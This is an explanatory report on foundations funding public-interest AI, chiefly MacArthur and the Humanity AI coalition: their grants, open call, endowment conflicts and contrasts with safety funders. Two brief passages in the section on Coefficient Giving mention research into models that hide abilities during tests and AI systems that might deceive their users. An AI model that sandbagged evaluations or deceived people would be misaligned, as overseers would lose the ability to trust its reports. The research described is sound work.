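Current AI is an international partnership for public-interest AI, meaning AI built or governed for the public's benefit, with a say for people outside the AI companies. It started with $400 million at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI*, the partnership hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years. It funds access to data in fields such as health and education, open standards and tools, and systems for auditing and public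 oversight.

In that announcement, MacArthur called itself a founding partner but did not state its share of the $400 million. The French government was a leading backer, and Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) also lists Google and Salesforce among the funders. *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (Kahn, 2025) described the foundation's purpose as creating "public goods" in AI.

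Google's involvement is a little awkward for MacArthur. Sears and Castleberry accept that companies must take part in evaluations and audits, but they write that nobody can "lean on them" to establish and maintain the methods. Current AI uses companies' money partly to do that work. This could work if people independent of the companies choose the grants and can publish results that embarrass a funder. Google's money is also useful for data and open tools, where the company's interests are less likely to conflict with the public's.

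MacArthur still counts Current AI among the commitments its technology grants support. In his May 2025 essay, Palfrey's main example of Current AI's work was linguistic diversity. That seems a sensible choice for a charity, because companies have little reason to spend heavily on a language whose speakers can't pay much.

### AI Opportunity

MacArthur added a second AI programme of its own, AI Opportunity, in 2025. It is one of the foundation's "Big Bets", large programmes that run for a limited time. The MacArthur Foundation's *New Work* says that the earlier Big Bets, on nuclear risks, Nigeria, criminal justice and climate, were due to end between 2023 and 2026, and that the board was choosing new subjects.

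The programme covers AI, the economy and work. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *AI Opportunity*, it will focus on young people in Chicago, AI that communities help develop, and charities' own use of AI. In early 2026 the foundation was still working out a strategy and looking for a first director. The recruiter Perrett Laver's notice, *Director, AI Opportunity*, set a deadline of 8 March and offered a salary starting at $210,100 and an initial term of five years. According to NextBillion's *Director, AI Opportunity*, MacArthur wanted a technologist who could use grants to widen access to good jobs.

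In February 2026 MacArthur announced $10 million in grants to support Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, and filed the announcement under its new AI Opportunity programme. One of these grants, described in MacArthur's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*, gives the Washington Center for Equitable Growth $1 million for work that includes measuring AI's effects on the economy and jobs, which fits the programme well. None of the eight grant descriptions mentions young people or Chicago, unsurprisingly for a programme that did not yet have a director.

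AI Opportunity may sometimes conflict with the older programme. If MacArthur helps charities adopt AI, many will probably become customers of the companies that other grantees are trying to restrain, and a charity that depends on a company's discounted software might hesitate to criticise it. Another of the February grants gives the Human Rights Data Analysis Group $500,000 to develop AI infrastructure for civil society, which could reduce this risk a little.

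### Evaluations and the endowment

By 2022 MacArthur had hired Social Policy Research Associates to evaluate Technology in the Public Interest. The foundation promises to post findings publicly "as they become available". When Sears and Castleberry introduced the new strategy, they wrote that the field had changed significantly since 2020, but they did not cite an evaluation or say how much of the change was due to MacArthur.

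The programme's success will be hard to evaluate because its targets have no numbers or dates. MacArthur expects to "demonstrate contributions" to outcomes such as better auditing practices and laws that protect the public interest, which almost any active funder could do. A better test would be to choose several AI rules in advance, including some that grantees supported unsuccessfully, and ask the officials involved whose evidence they used.

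In its strategy, MacArthur attributes AI companies' behaviour partly to their being "ultimately beholden to investors, not the public". MacArthur is itself an investor, and almost any broad holding of American shares includes Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, so it probably earns money from the industry it wants governments to restrain. Limits on AI that reduced those companies' profits could also reduce what MacArthur has to give away, though this doesn't make its grants insincere.

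American private foundations must report their investments in a public tax return, Form 990-PF. The return lists shares a foundation owns directly, but for investments made through a fund, it may list only the fund. If MacArthur owned shares in an AI company directly, it could also vote on resolutions about the company's safety practices, whereas a fund's manager usually votes on behalf of the fund's investors.

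In October 2026 the foundation announced $750 million for impact investments, which aim to do some social good as well as earn a return (MacArthur Foundation, *Dedicating $750 Million to Impact Investments*, 2026). That is about 8 percent of the endowment's 2024 value. Even if MacArthur kept all of that money out of companies whose conduct it objects to, its exposure to AI would depend mostly on how it invests the rest.

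## Humanity AI compared with AI giving from technology fortunes

Humanity AI is a coalition of ten American foundations that promised in October 2025 to spend $500 million over five years on giving the public more say over AI. MacArthur and Omidyar Network co-chair it, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025). The other members are the Ford, Mellon, Packard, Mozilla, Kapor, Lumina and Doris Duke foundations and the Siegel Family Endowment. Six of the ten also joined the $200 million pledge of 2023.

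### How the coalition works

The coalition has five issue areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Each member must make grants in at least one of them, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025). Mellon, which mostly supports the humanities, can therefore concentrate on artists and scholars and leave security to others.

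Members can make aligned grants, which come from their own budgets and count towards the shared pledge. They also pay into a pooled fund, from which the coalition makes grants jointly. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a charity that manages giving for other donors, holds the fund and hires the staff. The first executive director, Beth Goldberg, started in July 2026 after eight years at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds free technology for the public. Her projects there included a digital town hall in Bowling Green, Kentucky, that used AI, according to Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026).

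The MacArthur Foundation's launch announcement does not break down the $500 million by member. At least two members have published what they gave to the coalition itself. The Packard Foundation's grant list, *Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors*, shows $2.3 million over five years, and the Siegel Family Endowment gave $1 million and joined the advisory board. The pledge averages $50 million per member, so most of it will presumably take the form of aligned grants.

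That makes it hard to say how much of the pledge is new money. The MacArthur Foundation wrote of "new investments", but the Siegel Family Endowment wrote that it would "continue making aligned grants" and listed more than $10 million that it had already given to similar work. A foundation that already planned to spend $8 million a year on technology policy could count $40 million towards the pledge over five years without increasing its giving. To show how much is new, the members would have to publish what they spent on AI before October 2025 as well as what they have counted since.

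### The grants so far

MacArthur's $10 million of aligned grants from February 2026 went to eight organisations. The AI Now Institute, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics received $2 million each. New America, the Pulitzer Center and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth received $1 million each. Data & Society and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group received $500,000 each. The London grant, for a global forum on AI and social science, is a slightly odd fit for a coalition that describes its work as "U.S.-based", but it is consistent with Palfrey's argument in his essay on the AI arms race that foundations must support work abroad.

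On 12 May 2026 the coalition announced "more than $18 million" from the pooled fund. It had set aside $10 million of that for an open call that had not yet started, so it awarded $8 million. According to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, ten organisations received $500,000 each and the remaining $3 million went to a new programme called AI Civics. The announcement puts the number of grantees at 12, presumably because it includes both organisations that run AI Civics, Data & Society (the lead) and the Digital Public Library of America. They will start by holding discussions in libraries about how communities can influence AI.

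The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026), another version of the release, omits the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice. It therefore names only nine of the $500,000 grantees, and its listed grants fall $500,000 short.

Several of the other nine work on policy, including AI Now, the Center for Democracy and Technology and TechEquity. The Pulitzer Center helps journalists report on AI, and Student Defense is writing guidance for colleges adopting it. Kinfolk Tech uses art and technology to "reimagine how people remember".

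The $8 million is 1.6 percent of the pledge, and the full $18 million is 3.6 percent. MacArthur's aligned grants bring the total to $28 million, or 5.6 percent, although almost a quarter of the five years has passed. The other nine members may have made large aligned grants of their own, so the coalition isn't necessarily behind, but its announcements don't include a running total.

The early money mostly went to groups that the funders already knew. AI Now, the Pulitzer Center and Data & Society received money from both the pooled fund and MacArthur's aligned grants. In his 2025 *Dædalus* essay, Palfrey had praised Data & Society, TechEquity and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, and all three were in the pooled round. These are sensible choices for a funder that wants quick results, but they bring few new people into the debate.

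### The open call

Humanity AI (2026) announced its open call on 10 September and invited applicants "who have not typically seen themselves as having a role in shaping AI". Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) asks for projects in which the people most affected, such as teachers, workers or artists, set the goals. These projects could include writing rules for AI in schools, building a dataset with the consent of everyone in it, or opposing AI surveillance at work.

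The lead applicant must be an American charity, and individuals can apply through one. Grants last up to three years and come in three sizes:

- $75,000 to $150,000, for a pilot or a new group's first project.
- $150,000 to $500,000, for work that needs dedicated staff.
- $500,000 to $1 million, for coalitions or costly technical projects.

The coalition has not divided the $10 million between these tiers, so it could make anywhere from 10 to 133 grants.

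For projects that rely on an AI model, the coalition gives priority to open-weight and open-source models, which people can download and run on their own machines. A community that builds on one can keep using it even if the developer raises its prices or shuts down. But nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. Users can also remove its safeguards, though the risk from a school or theatre project is probably slight.

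The call covers three of the coalition's five areas: education; labour and the economy; and the humanities, arts and culture. It leaves out democracy and security. It also excludes pure research, training in how to use AI tools, and projects that mainly promote particular tools. Applications closed on 21 October, and the coalition does not appear to have announced any winners by early December.

### Palfrey's case for philanthropy

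Palfrey argues that foundations can do something for AI that companies and governments can't. They lack the profit motive that drives technology firms, and they can provide "patient capital", money that doesn't have to produce a return or a result by a set date. If foundations only met immediate needs, he writes, it would be more efficient for the government to tax the money and spend it directly. He thinks foundations deserve their tax advantages because they can pay for slow changes that nobody else will support.

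Slow grantmaking is easier to defend for climate change or nuclear weapons than for AI. Humanity AI took seven months to make its first pooled grants and more than nine to put a director in place, and the most advanced models changed considerably during that time. Slow grants are still useful for building institutions, such as a research group that can advise legislators for ten years, but they are badly suited to influencing a bill that Congress will vote on next month.

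In his essay on the arms race, Palfrey also presents philanthropy as a model for governments. A foundation "could exhaust all its resources in a year and still fall short", so it has to work with others, and he thinks this approach should be "a blueprint for global powers". The comparison is weak because foundations have little to lose by cooperating. MacArthur is no worse off if Ford learns something useful first, but a government may believe that a rival with better AI could defeat it in a war.

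He is more persuasive about the practical help foundations can give. After the UN climate summit of 2021, American foundations put hundreds of millions of dollars into the Global Methane Hub, which helps countries that doubted they had the technical capacity to cut their emissions. Foundations could do something similar for AI by paying for experts in countries that can't afford to test models or check whether others are keeping to a treaty.

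Palfrey concedes in *Dædalus* that philanthropy and the technology industry both "concentrate a great deal of wealth in the hands of the few" and that both are relatively unregulated. He adds that some large donors have backed policies that harmed communities more than they helped, and he cites critics such as Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford. In *Just Giving* (2018), Reich describes the large foundation as a form of power that is hard to reconcile with democracy, since it lets rich people direct tax-subsidised money with little accountability. But he defends foundations that run long-term experiments that neither markets nor elected governments would try. This is close to Palfrey's defence, and it sets a fairly demanding standard for Humanity AI, because general support for well-known think tanks is not very experimental.

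### Coefficient Giving and catastrophic risk

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It looks for causes where a dollar will do the most good, so it spends heavily on preventing AI catastrophes, because even a small reduction in the chance of a huge disaster could be worth a lot. Humanity AI focuses mainly on who decides how people build and use AI.

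The two approaches can lead to very different grants about the same AI model. If a warehouse company uses the model to schedule shifts, Humanity AI might fund workers' efforts to negotiate limits on its use. Coefficient Giving would be more likely to fund research into whether the model hides some of its abilities during tests.

Coefficient Giving has also made single funding decisions larger than the total Humanity AI's pooled fund has announced. In 2019 it committed $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. In 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. Its grantees include Redwood Research, which studies how to stay in control of AI systems that might be trying to deceive their users.

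Its interest in AI extends beyond catastrophes. In 2026 it sought projects to improve health and economic outcomes in a world that AI might transform, according to fundsforNGOs' *RFPs* (2026). It offered grants of up to $10 million, equal to the total for Humanity AI's open call.

The Astralis Foundation, another safety funder, ran a call of almost the same size as Humanity AI's, with a deadline two days later. Its call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China could make AI safer, for instance by evaluating models or checking whether others comply with an agreement. Palfrey endorsed outside verification and treaties in September 2026, so his views on those subjects match the Astralis call better than his own coalition's call.

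| Call or fund, 2026 | Total | Size of grants | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI, open call | $10 million | $75,000 to $1 million | Community-led AI projects in the United States |
| Astralis Foundation | About $10 million | Mostly $100,000 to $2 million | Helping middle powers make AI safer |
| Coefficient Giving, health and economy | $10 million to $30 million | Under $100,000 to $10 million | Better health and incomes as AI advances |
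| OpenAI Foundation, People-First AI Fund | $50 million | About $307,000 on average | Local charities exploring AI |

### The OpenAI Foundation's grants to charities

The OpenAI Foundation is the charity that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it. In *Supporting Communities* (2026), it announced on 1 October $50 million for 163 American non-profits, after a first fund of the same size in 2025. The recipients are arts organisations, local newsrooms and providers of services such as legal aid. JustFix in New York is exploring tools to help tenants understand their rent records, and Honolulu Civil Beat uses AI to make Hawaii's legislative records easier to search.

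These grants resemble MacArthur's in some ways. They are unrestricted, which is also how MacArthur prefers to give, and MacArthur plans to help charities use AI through its AI Opportunity programme. JustFix says tenants are shaping its work, so it might well have qualified for Humanity AI's open call.

The OpenAI Foundation mostly supports charities that are learning to use AI, and none of its three priorities is to oversee the companies that make it. Recipients may choose any company's product or none, but OpenAI still stands to gain if thousands of charity workers come to depend on AI. Because the money is unrestricted, a newsroom could use it to investigate OpenAI, and it would be a good sign if a recipient did.

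The Gates Foundation and the Ballmer Group, both built on Microsoft wealth, were among the funders that promised $1 billion over 15 years for AI tools to help public defenders, parole officers and social workers, The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted. That is about $67 million a year, compared with Humanity AI's $100 million.

### Shared money and shared grantees

Half of Humanity AI's members have technology money themselves, so the group's contrast with technology donors is only partial. Pierre Omidyar founded eBay, David Packard co-founded Hewlett-Packard and Mitch Kapor founded Lotus, an early software company. David Siegel co-founded Two Sigma, a hedge fund that trades by computer. Mozilla's browser business earns most of its income from a search deal with Google.

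Some grantees also take money from different kinds of funders. EleutherAI, a non-profit that studies how AI systems make decisions, has received grants from Open Philanthropy, Omidyar Network and two AI companies, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*. The Rockefeller Foundation, which is separate from the charity that holds Humanity AI's pooled fund, has formed a $50 million partnership with the OpenAI Foundation to bring advanced AI into city services.

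Six large technology companies started Partnership on AI, which received $500,000 from the pooled fund and has companies among its members. Partnership on AI (2026) plans to use its mix of companies, academics and campaigners to work out how to assess AI agents early in their development. Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* includes it among the groups that reveal what is happening with AI, "not just what companies claim is happening". It may be able to do that, since companies share things with fellow members that they wouldn't tell a critic, but they can leave if they dislike what it publishes.

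### Criticisms of both kinds of funder

People who worry about extreme risks from AI could reasonably complain that Humanity AI neglects those risks. Its launch announcement uses driverless cars and automated loan decisions as its examples of security. None of the descriptions of the ten $500,000 grants mentions catastrophe or loss of control over AI, and the open call leaves out security.

Palfrey answered in *Dædalus* that others cover those questions well, and Coefficient Giving's budget supports his claim. Some of the coalition's work could also help with both kinds of harm. If AI Now persuaded a legislature to let outside auditors inspect models, the auditors could look for dangerous abilities as well as bias. Still, the coalition promised to hold developers to "the highest standards" of safety, and it could pay for some technical testing. Palfrey endorsed measures against extreme risk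 three days after the open call began, so the call's terms may not reflect his current view.

The opposite complaint is that safety funders are too close to the industry. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He later went to work for Anthropic, in which Moskovitz was an early investor. A funder in this position might avoid supporting campaigns that would hurt those companies. But METR's critical reviews of Anthropic show that an evaluator can be close to a company and still criticize it. Closeness seems more dangerous in a funder than in an evaluator, because readers can check a published review but rarely learn which proposals a funder turned down.

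Neither kind of funder answers to voters. Palfrey defends philanthropy by saying that donors hold many views, and he calls this pluralism one of its great strengths. But rich donors can disagree with one another and still exclude most people from their decisions. Palfrey also speaks well of participatory grantmaking, in which people outside a foundation help decide who gets its money. This approach would answer the criticism better than an open call in which communities propose projects and the coalition alone picks the winners.

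Humanity AI's budget is also tiny compared with what companies spend. The whole pledge is a quarter of what one start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, raised in its first funding round, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*. Palfrey told the magazine that even MacArthur's entire $9 billion wouldn't come close to matching the industry. His co-chair, Michele Jawando of Omidyar Network, said the aim was to "pull up a few more chairs at the table".

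This reply is fair for research and advice. A policy group needs money for salaries rather than data centres, and a few good experts can make a real difference to legislators who otherwise hear mostly from companies. The reply is less convincing for elections. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million, about as much as Humanity AI plans to spend in a year. It can use that money to help elect candidates who oppose strict AI laws, whereas American law forbids private foundations from supporting or opposing candidates.
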